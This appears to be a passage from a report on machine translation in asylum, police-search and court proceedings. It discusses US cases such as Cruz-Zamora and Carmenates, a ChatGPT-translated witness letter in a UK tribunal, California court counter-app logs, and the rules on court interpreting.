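Only one of these examples is a clear omission, probably because a wrong word can conflict with another document and prompt someone to check the original, while a missing sentence rarely does.

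### How a discrepancy sinks a claim

An asylum seeker in the United States fills in Form I-589 in English, signs it under penalty of perjury and usually attaches a written statement. An asylum officer or an immigration judge then questions the applicant. By that time the file may also hold notes from a screening interview at the border or in detention, so there can be three or more versions of the same events, each translated by a different interpreter or tool.

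Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, a decision-maker may base a credibility finding on whether the applicant's written and oral statements, whenever they were made, are consistent with each other and with the rest of the evidence. An inconsistency can count even if it is not central to the claim. An *adverse credibility finding*, a decision not to believe the applicant, usually ends the case because many asylum seekers have little evidence beyond their own testimony. A federal appeals court must accept the finding unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude otherwise.

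So a judge could lawfully hold the change from "I" to "we" against the Afghan woman even if her claim did not depend on having been alone. However, the judge must consider the circumstances in which she made each statement, and a bad translation is plainly one of them. The Board of Immigration Appeals also held in *Matter of Y-I-M-* (2019) that applicants must have had an opportunity to explain a discrepancy before a judge relies on it. But an applicant who cannot read English does not know that her statement contains the word "we". If the judge asks who was with her, she can only repeat that she was alone, and the contradiction remains until someone checks the original Pashto.

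If the tool omits a second arrest from the written statement and the applicant describes it at the hearing, the arrest looks like a late embellishment. Judges draw that inference, although several appeals courts give an omission less weight than a direct contradiction.

### Who has to translate, and who has to interpret

Foreign-language documents need a certified English translation. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs the asylum offices, requires the translator to certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent in the language. The immigration courts, a separate system within the Department of Justice, require a similar certificate. Neither rule mentions machine translation. Someone who knows both languages could run a statement through a translation tool, correct the result and certify it, but someone who knows no Pashto cannot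 honestly do this for a Pashto statement.

The application form is the weak point. Its answers are written directly in English, so there is no foreign-language document and no translator's certificate. Instead, anyone who prepares the form for an applicant declares that they read it back to the applicant in a language the applicant understands. This was the only real safeguard for Carlos, who could not read. A fellow detainee signed the declaration, and Dias mentions that Carlos relied day to day on asylum seekers from India and El Salvador.

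Who must find an interpreter depends on the stage of the case. The government arranges one for the first screening interview, and the immigration courts supply one for hearings. But at a USCIS asylum office, the applicant must bring and pay for a competent interpreter, and USCIS may treat failing to bring one as a failure to appear. The agency provided telephone interpreters during the pandemic and returned to this rule in September 2023.

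These rules leave applicants to get their written statements into English without any such help, which makes the statement the obvious place to use a free translation tool. The immigration courts once warned against this. In a footnote to a June 2023 memo, their director, David Neal, said that services such as Google Translate were not accurate enough for official documents or sworn statements, and that judges should not advise people to use them for court filings.

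The courts' acting director cancelled the memo in February 2025. Owen (2025), in *Cancellation of Director's Memorandum 23-02*, objects to the memo's tone and to its instructions on inspecting detention libraries and extending deadlines. The footnote was cancelled with the rest of the memo, without any discussion of machine translation. The cancellation still promises professional interpreting "in all appropriate cases", and the certification rule, which is a regulation, did not change. Kocher, in *AI Comes to Immigration Court*, reported on a later memo under which AI is "not prohibited" in immigration proceedings.

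### What the cases can prove

The figure most often quoted about machine translation in asylum cases is 40%, and there are two versions of it. Yaseen told Rest of World that if his organisation relied on machines, he would expect at least 40% of decisions on refugees' asylum applications to be wrong. This was a prediction about a hypothetical situation. In the other version, which Browning takes from later reporting, Respond's founder, Ariel Koren, said that one of the group's translators estimated that 40% of his Afghan cases had run into problems with machine translation. This is one person's impression of his own caseload, and a group that people turn to when something has gone wrong will see more problems than average. The problems also may not have affected the outcomes of the cases. Neither version supports the claim that machine translation causes 40% of Afghan refusals.

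Respond also has an interest in the answer, because it supplies human translators, asks for donations to pay them and argues that machine translation is taking their jobs. The other organisations in the Rest of World report, Tarjimly and the Refugee Translation Project, also provide human translation, and the Refugee Translation Project refuses to use machine translation. These interests are a good reason to discount the organisations' general warnings somewhat, but a weaker reason to doubt their reports of specific errors like "beautiful horizon", which translators are best placed to notice. But asylum files are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the originals with the translations.

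There is also no usable denominator for calculating an error rate. Browning cites a description of Respond as having translated more than 13,000 asylum applications, but nobody searched them for machine errors, so that total can't show whether such errors are rare. No public dataset links translation errors to refusals, and ordinary court records would be a poor place to find the link. When a judge rejects a claim because two accounts conflict, the decision will read like any other adverse credibility finding unless someone has already traced the conflict to the software.

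The cases make it likely that machine translation has contributed to some refusals. They do not establish how many, and they provide little evidence about the tools of 2026.

### The cost of having no translation

Many asylum seekers cannot get a trained human translator, which is what critics tend to compare machine translation with. Requests to Tarjimly for Afghan languages quadrupled in 2022, and Rest of World found that Dari and Pashto were most in demand at the Refugee Translation Project. The supply of translators is also insecure. In 2026, Respond Crisis Translation's *They come for us translators because translators are a threat to authoritarianism* appealed for money for Afghan translators at risk of deportation.

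Dias reports, using ICE's own figures, that Portuguese was the only one of the ten most requested languages for which ICE met fewer than 90% of requests for language services. ICE met no more than half of the requests for all but two of more than 20 Indigenous languages. ICE (2025) reported spending $4.5 million on professional interpretation, translation and transcription in fiscal 2024, when requests for written translation and audio transcription rose by 57%.

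*Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026) describes a hypothetical Guatemalan woman who speaks K'iche', a Mayan language, and only a few words of Spanish. Officials press her to continue in Spanish. When she insists on an interpreter, she waits in detention for months, unable to talk to a doctor, and considers giving up her claim. *Lost in Translation* (Pacheco, 2026) also identifies inadequate language access as a particular barrier for Indigenous migrants. Machine translation would not necessarily help, because an app may not exist for small languages, and a poor one can lose as much of an applicant's story as pushing her into Spanish does.

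A policy director at Respond told PBS in 2023 that CBP One, the border agency's phone app, worked only in English, Spanish and, in some cases, Haitian Creole, and that people had reported mistranslations in the Creole version.

What machine translation should be compared with depends on its use. A detainee with chest pains is better off with a translation app than with gestures, since the doctor can ask again and watch the patient's reaction. A signed statement can't be corrected this way, and the government can quote it at a hearing years later. But waiting for a translator is also risky, because applicants generally have to file within a year of arriving.

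### The agencies' own use of translation tools

Immigration officials also use machine translation. USCIS instructed officers to check applicants' social media accounts with Google Translate, according to a 2019 ProPublica investigation cited by Rest of World. Large translation companies such as LanguageLine, TransPerfect and Lionbridge have contracts with immigration agencies and advertise machine translation. Each agency decides whether to use that option, so a contract does not prove that the agency used machine translation.

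The best-documented tool is ICE's "Real-Time Language Translation Services", built with Microsoft Azure. While the tool was still in development, ICE's parent department, Homeland Security, decided that it did not affect people's rights. Just Security attributed this decision partly to an assurance that ICE would not use the tool "alone" for material vital to someone's rights or benefits, and objected that agents would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines. The department also exempted tools that translate emails and phone data, reasoning that a human reviews the output.

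FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the July 2026 inventory now lists the translation tool as high-impact, a category that requires testing before use, staff training and monitoring for harm. The inventory gives the tool's start date as June 2025. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, praised the entry for disclosing the vendor, risks and safeguards, but pointed out that ICE had been using the tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public list disclosed it. ICE does not decide asylum claims, but its interview notes can end up alongside an asylum application, where a mistranslated answer adds another version of the applicant's account to reconcile.

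USCIS also compares asylum applications using software called Asylum Text Analytics, which scans the narrative sections for shared wording that might indicate copied stories. Browning thinks such a system could disadvantage people with limited English. Machine translation could plausibly make this worse, because a tool may translate similar accounts into similar phrasing, but there is no documented case.

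Hearings still rely on human interpreters. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in July 2026 that people involved in remote immigration hearings found that technology limited the interpretation options, but they did not think these and other problems outweighed the benefits.

### Canada and Europe

Two Canadian decisions show that using a translation tool can count against someone even when the translation is accurate. Both concerned couples in immigration cases outside the asylum system. In *Hani* (2017), as Browning summarises it, the tribunal took the couple's reliance on machine translation as a sign that the language barrier was too great for a genuine marriage. In *McDonald* (2018), it took such reliance as a lack of effort to learn English.

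The EU's Pact on Asylum and Migration, which introduces faster border procedures, took effect on 12 June 2026, but a separate package of amendments postponed AI Act obligations that would have covered asylum authorities. Johari (2026) argues that these authorities must still provide a fair procedure, including when AI helps produce the factual record, because the ban on returning people to persecution already requires it.

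Britain has had a dispute over a ChatGPT translation of a witness letter, which Lee (2026) discusses in *AA v SOSHD*. Unlike the United States, it also has an official spot check of AI output in asylum files. The output comes from a tool that the Home Office introduced in April 2026 to summarise asylum interviews. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked (22%) failed. This is not a translation error rate, because the tool does not translate the interviews. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that the error rate was higher than in the pilot, and that specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview, but they do not see the summary that the decision-maker reads.

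## How judges treated machine-translated evidence

The ChatGPT letter in *AA v SOSHD* was noticed because the chatbot had left its own remark in the English text. Errors in machine-translated evidence are usually harder to spot, and courts have disagreed about what to do when a party alleges one. Most of the rulings are American and concern drivers who seemed to consent to police searches of their cars.

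### A chatbot's offer at the end of a letter

*AA* was an appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the Home Office's refusals of asylum. Judge CJ Williams gave the decision on 5 October 2026. In a letter supporting the appellant, a witness known as YR had written that the two had been politically active together in Egypt and that the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood.

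The letter had no statement of truth, the signed declaration that belongs in a formal witness statement, so the judge began by asking YR how he had drafted it. According to the passages Lee quotes from the judgment, YR answered that he had written it with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. But the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", add notarisation language or make the wording more neutral. The judge thought this looked like a chatbot's prompt for further instructions, and asked whether YR had used AI to draft the letter. YR then said that he had written it himself in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions to check that the meaning was the same.

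The offer is an addition. Both the daughter and the appellant's solicitors had let it through, though the solicitors could have spotted it without knowing Arabic. The daughter may have missed it because she checked each Arabic sentence against the English, a method that can miss an English sentence with no Arabic counterpart. The judge called it unfortunate that the tribunal had to notice the problem instead of the solicitors.

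Mr Lack, who argued against YR's evidence, did not ask the judge to give it less weight because YR had used ChatGPT. The judge recorded that YR had used AI for translation and that there had been "some human involvement". If ChatGPT had composed the letter, its contents might not have been YR's evidence at all, but YR said the account was his own and was present to answer questions about it. Because nobody argued the point, the tribunal did not have to decide how much weight a machine translation deserves, so the case only weakly supports giving such evidence full weight.

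Mr Lack argued instead that YR's evidence went beyond what the appellant had said about his own involvement. A translation error could matter a great deal to that argument, because if ChatGPT had turned a vaguer Arabic phrase into "distinguished", the error would have widened the gap between the two accounts. Nothing suggests that it did, and anyone who reads Arabic could check the original letter.

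A stray chatbot sentence is also risky because it makes a genuine letter look fabricated. In the same week, Rose reported that the Upper Tribunal, the next level of appeal, had warned about AI's ability to generate documents and other material for immigration cases (*AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*, 2026).

### "¿Puedo buscar el auto?"

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires police to have a warrant before they search someone's property. One exception is consent, which the prosecution has to prove. If it cannot, and no other exception applies, the court will usually *suppress* the evidence, so the prosecution cannot use it at trial. When an officer and a driver share no language, the prosecution's proof of consent depends on the translation.

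The best-known case is *United States v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in 2018. Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Cruz-Zamora's car because its registration was suspended. Wolting spoke no Spanish and Cruz-Zamora very little English, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. Wolting gave him a warning and said "Adios", then called him back, asked more questions and asked to search the car. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

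Wolting testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and had pointed to his eyes and then to the car. Google Translate mistranslated "search" in the first version, giving "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The verb *buscar* means "to look for", so the Spanish question is whether the trooper may look for the car. Translated back into English, it became "Can I find the car".

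Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia, who had transcribed and translated the recording from the patrol car's camera, said that a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car in quite that way. Sara Gardner, who reviewed the recording, counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. At one point he seemed to repeat a question about his driving licence as "Do you have a driver for the license". Gardner thought that he could guess what some of the questions meant, but that a program that produced literal but nonsensical translations was not reliable enough for interpreting.

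She also testified that Google Translate cannot take context into account. This is overstated, since NMT does use the rest of the sentence, but the program had no information showing that the car was standing at the roadside and that nobody needed to find it.

Courts in that part of the country apply a two-part test for consent. Consent must be "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and the police must not have used express or implied duress or coercion. Judge Carlos Murguia found that the prosecution had not met the first part. The camera recorded Cruz-Zamora's answer, "Ah okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes", but nobody kept a record of what Wolting typed or what the screen displayed. Just before that answer, Wolting had asked Cruz-Zamora whether he understood, and he had said no. The judge could not tell what Cruz-Zamora was agreeing to, or whether he had taken the question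 for a command. The judge also found that Cruz-Zamora did not consent by standing at the roadside during the search, as Wolting had told him to.

The prosecution argued that the evidence should be admitted because Wolting had relied on the translation in good faith, and that someone who speaks no Spanish cannot check a live interpreter's work either. The judge replied that the good-faith exception ordinarily covers an officer's reliance on another person's mistake, and that Wolting had admitted a live interpreter would be more reliable. He said it might be reasonable to use the program to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, and he suppressed the drugs.

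### Answers the app left out

In the Pennsylvania case, the omissions were in the other direction, from the driver's Spanish into English. *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates* (Dubow, 2021) describes how Trooper Jeremy Hoy and Carmenates passed a phone back and forth, speaking into Google Translate. If the speaker paused mid-sentence or the other person interrupted, the app stopped recording and began to translate.

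On the patrol car's recording, Carmenates gives long answers in Spanish about his travel plans. The app left many of them untranslated and reduced others to short nonsense, such as "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". There was a large toy bear in the back of the car, so the app had kept at least a fragment of what he said. The court did not look into the cause, but the app's handling of pauses may have cut off some of the speech before translation began.

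These omissions affected what Hoy understood, but consent depended on what Carmenates understood. There, the problem began with Hoy's English wording. He asked to "see" the luggage, and Carmenates said yes and took out a suitcase. Hoy then pointed to a duffel bag, and pointed again to have him open it. The bags in the car held about 39 pounds of marijuana. Carmenates testified through a translator that he thought Hoy only wanted to see the luggage, and that once Hoy began pointing he did not think he could refuse. No interpreter gave an expert opinion on the app. The trial judge had the recording and Hoy's admission that Google Translate is "not 100 percent accurate at times".

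Pennsylvania courts ask whether consent was "an essentially free and unrestrained choice" in all the circumstances. The factors include the officer's manner, whether he directed the person's movements, and whether he said the person could leave or refuse. Hoy had not told Carmenates that he could do either. He still had Carmenates's licence and registration, and had kept him standing without a coat in December while Hoy sat in a heated car.

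Dubow, writing for a nine-judge bench of the state's Superior Court, upheld the trial judge's decision to suppress the marijuana. The nonsensical translations supported the finding of a substantial language barrier, but she put more weight on Hoy's choices. He knew the app made mistakes, yet he never offered the Spanish consent form he had in his car. He also used the word "see", which would have been vague even in a perfect translation, when he could have said "search" or "look inside".

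Three judges of the same court had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Com. v. Carmenates, V* (McLaughlin, 2020). They held that Google Translate had let the two men understand each other well enough, and that Carmenates showed his consent by opening the bag without complaint. They did not discuss the untranslated answers. They also reasoned that Hoy had returned the documents before asking about the luggage, although their own account of his testimony gave the reverse order. The court later withdrew the opinion and reheard the case.

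Carmenates had first objected that the app's English translation of his words was hearsay, then dropped the objection. The prosecution argued that the trial judge therefore should not have considered the app's reliability. Dubow answered that this confused whether a court may hear evidence with how much weight the evidence deserves. A defendant can accept that a machine translation is admissible and still argue that it proves little.

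### Rulings that accepted the translation

Other courts have accepted consent obtained through an app, even when the request used the same doubtful verb. Brann (2021), in *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza*, found only a handful of American rulings on the subject. In one, *Mendez-Bernal*, a federal court in Georgia accepted consent because the officer and the driver had managed to communicate through the app and a certified translation of their conversation indicated that the driver had agreed.

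*Salas Antuna*, a 2017 Texas case, also involved *buscar*. According to Grosdidier's *Using Google Translate to Obtain Search Consents*, the trooper first asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?", while pointing to his eyes and to the trunk, and the driver opened the trunk. The trooper got "¿Puedo buscar?" from Google Translate only after that search found nothing. The court accepted that the Spanish was imprecise but thought the trooper had reasonably relied on it. In *Cruz-Zamora*, Murguia distinguished the case because the Texas driver had shown by his actions that he understood the English.

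People make this mistake too. In *United States of America v. Pavel Leiva*, an Illinois officer asked in his own Spanish, "¿Puedo buscar su coche?", which literally means "Can I look for your car?" At trial, Judge Mills called the dispute "a question of linguistic interpretation and context". The appeals court found the meaning clear from the context, since the driver was standing near his car, which had not moved, and nobody could have thought that the officer needed help finding it. The same reasoning would have helped the prosecution in the Kansas case if Cruz-Zamora had not repeatedly shown his confusion.

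The result also depends on the legal test. Gruender (2020), in *United States v. Adan Garcia-Garcia*, asked whether a reasonable officer would have believed that the suspect understood and agreed, rather than what the suspect actually understood. An investigator at an Omaha bus station had used a phone app to ask for permission to search Garcia's *bolsa*, and found heroin in his suitcase. Garcia said he took the word to mean his backpack. His language expert testified that *bolsa* would not usually refer to luggage but could mean almost any bag, depending on the context. The investigator had earlier used the same word while pointing to Garcia's checked-bag ticket, and Garcia had answered all five questions asked through the app appropriately. The court upheld the search, with one judge dissenting.

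Griffin (2025) also ruled for the prosecution in *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres*. A Kentucky trooper typed short, direct questions into Google Translate and showed the driver the Spanish. The driver answered in English and nodded when the trooper asked to search the car. On appeal, his lawyers produced screenshots in which the program had translated "search" as the Spanish word for "register". Griffin called this a hypothetical concern because there was no evidence of a mistranslation during the stop itself and the driver had shown no confusion.

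These outcomes are a poor guide to how well the apps translated. Appeals courts largely defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, so the judges in *Garcia-Garcia* and *Ceja-Torres* upheld findings in favour of the police, and those in *Carmenates* upheld a finding against them. The sample is also skewed, because the drivers went to court only after the police found drugs. A driver who misread the question but had no drugs in the car would have driven away, and no court would have ruled on the translation.

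### What it took to contest an error

Brann had more of the translation to examine than Murguia did, but less help interpreting it. In February 2020, Corporal Mark Conrad stopped Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza in Pennsylvania and told her through Google Translate, "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" The app spoke its translations aloud, so the recording captured the Spanish. According to an FBI linguist's transcript, the Spanish meant "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right". The translation had turned a question into a statement, which Brann considered significantly more coercive.

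The prosecution did not call the linguist to testify, so Brann refused to presume that the transcript's translations were accurate. He also noted that nobody had offered evidence that *registrar*, the verb the app appeared to have used, means "to search". He concluded that Ramirez-Mendoza had not consented, writing that the app might be useful for basic conversation, but "it need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent". He still admitted the drugs, because her false identification and other suspicious circumstances gave the police probable cause to search the car without her consent.

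*Registrar* is an ordinary Spanish verb for searching a car or a person, as well as for registering something. The prosecution in Pennsylvania therefore failed to prove a meaning that a bilingual witness could easily have confirmed. The Kentucky driver's lawyers probably had the same verb in their screenshots and presented a correct translation as an error, and Griffin did not question that reading.

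| Ruling | Record of the exchange | Evidence about the Spanish | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cruz-Zamora* (2018) | The driver's answers, but not the app's text | Two interpreters | Rejected |
| *Garcia-Garcia* (2020) | Video with sound | One language expert | Accepted |
| *Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021) | Video, including the app's spoken output | Transcript by a linguist who did not testify | Rejected, but drugs admitted |
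| *Carmenates* (2021) | Video, including the untranslated answers | The driver's own testimony | Rejected |
| *Ceja-Torres* (2025) | The trooper's testimony | Defence screenshots | Accepted |

A recording is especially useful for detecting omissions. Even someone who knows no Spanish can listen to the Carmenates recording and hear a long answer followed by little or no English. With a written statement, only the original text allows a similar check. Recordings help less when the translation is shown on a screen. A patrol car's camera will pick up a phone that reads its translation aloud, but it may miss words displayed on a laptop.

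Running the program again later is a weak substitute for a saved copy of the original translation. The sentence "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" was a reconstruction, based on what Trooper Wolting remembered typing. Gardner testified that Google uses feedback from users to change its translations, so a later attempt may not reproduce what the driver saw. Murguia gave the reconstruction weight because the trooper had supplied the wording and the recording showed a confused driver, two kinds of support that the Kentucky screenshots lacked.

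A missing record hurts the side that has to prove its case. In Kansas that was the prosecution, which lost its evidence partly because nobody had saved the text. In the United States, an asylum seeker has to prove her own claim. If she dictated her statement into an app and kept only the English, she has no original to help her contest an adverse credibility finding that rests on a translation error.

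## Machine translation in California courts, and the rules courts have adopted

California's courts kept logs from the translation app they put on their public counters, whereas nobody in the Kansas search case had kept a copy of what Google Translate displayed. Legal aid lawyers obtained some of the logs through records requests to 13 county courts and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. On 19 August 2026, California Rural Legal Assistance and 34 other organisations wrote to the Council about what they had found. Their letter, Language Access Advocates' *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), reports that at least 32 county courts used machine translation at counters and self-help centres at some point between about 2020 and 2026.

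### An app for the counter

The app grew out of a 2017 instruction from California's chief justice to explore voice-to-text translation for places where court staff help the public. The Judicial Council of California's *Voice-to-Text Language Services Outside the Courtroom* (2020) describes how a working group tested software from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The group recorded scripts of common counter conversations and scored each product from 0 to 5 on how accurately it transcribed and translated them. It tested only English and Spanish, and decided not to apply courtroom standards, because no standard existed for translation at a counter. The group recommended a pilot with the highest-scoring product.

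The app went live in July 2021, according to slides by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) in the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025). The Council had hired the NCSC, a non-profit that advises state courts, to develop training for the app's users. At the time of the slides, the app offered more than 130 languages and dialects. Google's standard NMT system handled all of them except Spanish, for which the courts used a customised Google model. The NCSC counted 28 courts with access, while a slide attached to the advocates' letter lists 31, one of them an appellate court. The advocates' starting date of about 2020 is probably too early, since the working group was still recommending a pilot in October 2020.

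The Council intended the app for short, simple exchanges when no other language help was reasonably available. An expert reviewed the Spanish conversations only to improve the software, after people at the counter had already received the translations. The advocates write that nobody reviewed the conversations in other languages.

### What the logs show

In one exchange, a Spanish speaker asked a clerk for the final paperwork on a DUI (driving under the influence), but the app's English translation said the person had an IUD (a contraceptive device). The error seems to have started in speech recognition. The speaker apparently pronounced the letters as in English, and the app transcribed them as "DIU hay". DIU is the Spanish abbreviation for IUD, so the app correctly translated a wrong transcript. The person tried again, explaining that a lawyer needed proof of payment, and the clerk answered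 that the court had no new case for them. In December 2021, another person typed the letters as they sound, "diguay", and the app left the word untranslated. The clerk kept asking for a driving licence, apparently unaware that a DUI was the obstacle.

The app also omitted words in two other exchanges. In October 2021, a Punjabi speaker who had come about divorce papers asked what something cost, and the clerk said $2,000. The person replied that they did not have so much money, but the app dropped the negation and the clerk read "I have so much money". In November 2023, a clerk was explaining how a plea could reduce a traffic fine, and the app transcribed the explanation as "It's a plea offer means no contest". Its Spanish translation meant "It means there is no competition". The advocates object to "competition", which mistranslates the legal term, but the app also left out the plea offer.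 The second omission occurred more than two years after the launch, in the only language with a customised model and expert review.

The logs also show people repairing errors, which the letter mostly omits. The Punjabi speaker's next reply, 34 seconds after the lost negation, was translated as "I have no money". In January 2022, a clerk told someone to ask the judge to reduce a fine, but the app turned this into "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and translated that into Spanish. The clerk repeated the instruction 18 seconds later, and this time the Spanish translation was to ask the judge to reduce the fine.

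Clerks could catch some mistakes in the English transcript. One clerk repeated a phrase five times while the app wrote "community deaths", "deps" and "deck", and stopped once it wrote "community debt". But the transcript shows only whether the app transcribed the speech correctly. A clerk who knows no Punjabi cannot check the translation into Punjabi.

Clearing up a misunderstanding also takes patience. In August 2021, the app turned someone's speech into "Honda navi" and "Not alive handanovic", perhaps because it was set to the wrong language. The clerk told the person they weren't making sense and ended the conversation 85 seconds after the first message.

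These examples don't establish an error rate, because the advocates chose them, the letter gives no total number of conversations, and most of the dated examples come from the app's first six months. The logs cover only the conversations at the counter, so it is an inference that people left with wrong information about their cases, though a reasonable one in the DUI exchanges.

Court staff had a higher opinion of the app. In 18 survey responses attached to the letter, they rated the app's accuracy from 1 to 10, with a median of 7.5. One of the two 10s came from a counter that had not used the app yet. Staff who don't know the other language can judge how smoothly a conversation went, but not whether the translation was right. Eight respondents said they had needed a human interpreter to answer a legal question. San Benito's court listed the courtroom as one of the places where it used the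 app, "for emergency use only", although the Council had designed the app for use outside courtrooms.

The NCSC, the Council's consultant, surveyed 15 people at 11 courts, held focus groups with five courts and visited three. It heard that the app worked well for short exchanges but had trouble with legal terms, longer messages and the public's speech. The NCSC and the advocates largely agree on these weaknesses but disagree about whether courts kept to the app's limits. The logs support the advocates, since they include exchanges about restraining orders, pleas and fines. The letter says courts stopped using the app in April 2026 but gives no reason.

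### Orange County's document translator

Orange County's court used the counter app too, and its two survey responses rated the app 9 and 3. For written material, the court built the Court Application for Translation (CAT), which translates court information and documents into Spanish and Vietnamese. The court started with a Microsoft translation system. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* reports that the court trained this system on the Judicial Council's legal glossaries and on real court forms and notices. NCSC's *Navigating AI in court translation* adds that the court hired certified translators and interpreters to check quality, tracked errors and put disclaimers on translated documents.

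A translator who compares a draft notice with the English can restore a missing line before anyone relies on it, whereas the counter app's translation reaches the person within seconds, leaving no time for that check. A customised vocabulary also helps with a common mistake, choosing the wrong sense of a word. In another court's pilot, NCSC staff saw "court" translated as various kinds of sports court, and the clerks could not see why people were confused.

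NCSC lists lower costs and faster turnaround among CAT's benefits but gives no figures for either, or for how many errors reviewers find. The program is a good model for arranging a check, but there is no public evidence of how well the check works.

### What the rules forbid, allow and require

Most of the law on court interpreting is older than machine translation tools. The most detailed advice for American state courts is in the NCSC's guide, *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025). In Europe, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) addresses its *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (2026) to judicial authorities in the Council's member states. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Neither the guide nor the guidelines are law. The binding rules are statutes such as the US Court Interpreters Act, which the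 Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* explains to federal courts, and EU Directive 2010/64 on criminal proceedings.

| Text | Does it bind? | Speech or documents | Who must review machine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spulak's guide | No | Both | A professional legal translator, for documents |
| CEPEJ's guidelines | No | Speech | "Appropriate human oversight", with no named reviewer |
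| Court Interpreters Act | Yes, federal courts | Speech | Not addressed |
| Federal judiciary policy | Internal guidance for federal courts | Mainly speech, with short provisions on documents | Not addressed |
| Directive 2010/64 | Yes, every EU state except Denmark | Both, in criminal cases | Not addressed |

Spulak advises courts never to use machine translation in the courtroom or to convey legal or procedural information. The guide allows staff to use it for brief exchanges such as directions to the bathroom, for referrals to other services, and to find out roughly what someone needs before getting an interpreter. Even directions require care, because someone sent to the wrong courtroom could miss a hearing. Courts may use machine translation to draft forms, instructions and transcripts if a professional legal translator reviews them. Spulak also recommends informed consent, a complaints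 procedure and a stored record of the system's input and output. This advice would rule out most of the California exchanges described above, which concerned fines, pleas and restraining orders, but the guide appeared almost four years after the app's launch.

In guidelines adopted in June 2026, CEPEJ does not ban automated interpreting but asks courts to be open about using it, to provide ways of verifying or correcting the output, and to review the practice periodically. The guidelines do not require the person in charge of oversight to know both languages, so an omission in a fluent translation could still pass unnoticed.

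Under the CEPEJ guidelines, interpreters should keep pauses, hesitations and false starts. In the DUI exchange, the human translator kept an "um" that the app dropped. The guidelines also recommend that recordings made for quality checks capture both the original speech and the interpretation. If a court cannot find a qualified interpreter, CEPEJ suggests using one who works remotely or from another country, two interpreters working through a third language, or, exceptionally, a bilingual member of the community, but it does not suggest software.

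Under the Court Interpreters Act, a federal judge must appoint an interpreter in cases brought by the United States if a party or witness mainly speaks a language other than English and this hampers their understanding or communication. The interpreter swears to interpret accurately. Federal policy lists eight sources of interpreters in order of preference, from certified staff to outside agencies, and none of them is software. Courts may use uncertified interpreters only when they cannot find a certified one, not to save money. Contracts with agencies must state that summary interpretation is unacceptable, which rules out one kind of omission. Defendants can waive their right to an interpreter, but only on the record, with the judge's approval and after the judge has explained the consequences through an interpreter.

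The Act does not cover immigration courts or written translation, and in civil cases between private parties, people who need a spoken-language interpreter must generally find and pay for their own. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, a judge may order a party to file foreign-language evidence in English, and that party is responsible for translating it. People who receive a court document they cannot read must also arrange their own translation. The office's policy suggests where to find qualified translators but does not require one or mention machine translation. A chatbot could therefore, in principle, translate a letter in a federal case where the defendant's testimony goes through a sworn interpreter.

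Directive 2010/64 gives suspects and defendants a right to interpreting and to written translations of essential documents, which include detention decisions, charges and judgments. The state pays, and the quality must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair. The directive does not mention machine translation, so a court would have to judge a machine-translated indictment by that general standard. Authorities may leave out passages that a defendant does not need in order to understand the case, and they may sometimes give an oral summary instead of a written translation. These omissions differ from software dropping a line unnoticed, because a person has to decide that the passage is irrelevant.

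California's courts must also follow Title VI of the federal Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination based on national origin by bodies that receive federal money, and a similar ban in state law. The advocates argue that both require accurate language help at counters as well as in hearings. The Daily Journal's *California courts brace for cuts, interpreter shortages, AI challenges* (2025) reported that the Judicial Council approved AI rules in July 2025. According to the advocates, these rules bar staff from putting confidential information into public generative AI systems and require them to check the output for errors. The advocates want the same safeguards for all machine translation, and point out that the distinction between it and generative AI is fading because Google Translate now uses Google's Gemini models.

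### Moves towards wider use

Federal policy on language access loosened in 2025. In March, an executive order made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order that had directed agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In July, a Justice Department memo presented AI and machine translation as cost-effective ways to overcome language barriers. Title VI remained in force, but the change weakened the guidance built around it. Language Access Advocates still rely on the department's 2000 guidance, which accompanied the revoked order, and do not mention the revocation.

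Other federal bodies still call for a qualified person to check machine translations. The advocates cite a December 2025 purchasing guide from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, and a May 2026 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights. Neither document binds a state court. The strongest federal requirement for human review applies to health care.

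Some proposals would extend machine translation beyond the court counter. A 2025 Wisconsin bill proposed letting courts use AI or other machine translation in place of an interpreter. In Poland, a 2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs report recommended automatic interpreting in court proceedings and machine translation of selected documents. Biel (2026), in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation*, considers the claims behind the Polish recommendation unsubstantiated and mentions similar initiatives in Greece and the Czech Republic.

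### Translation under the EU's AI Act

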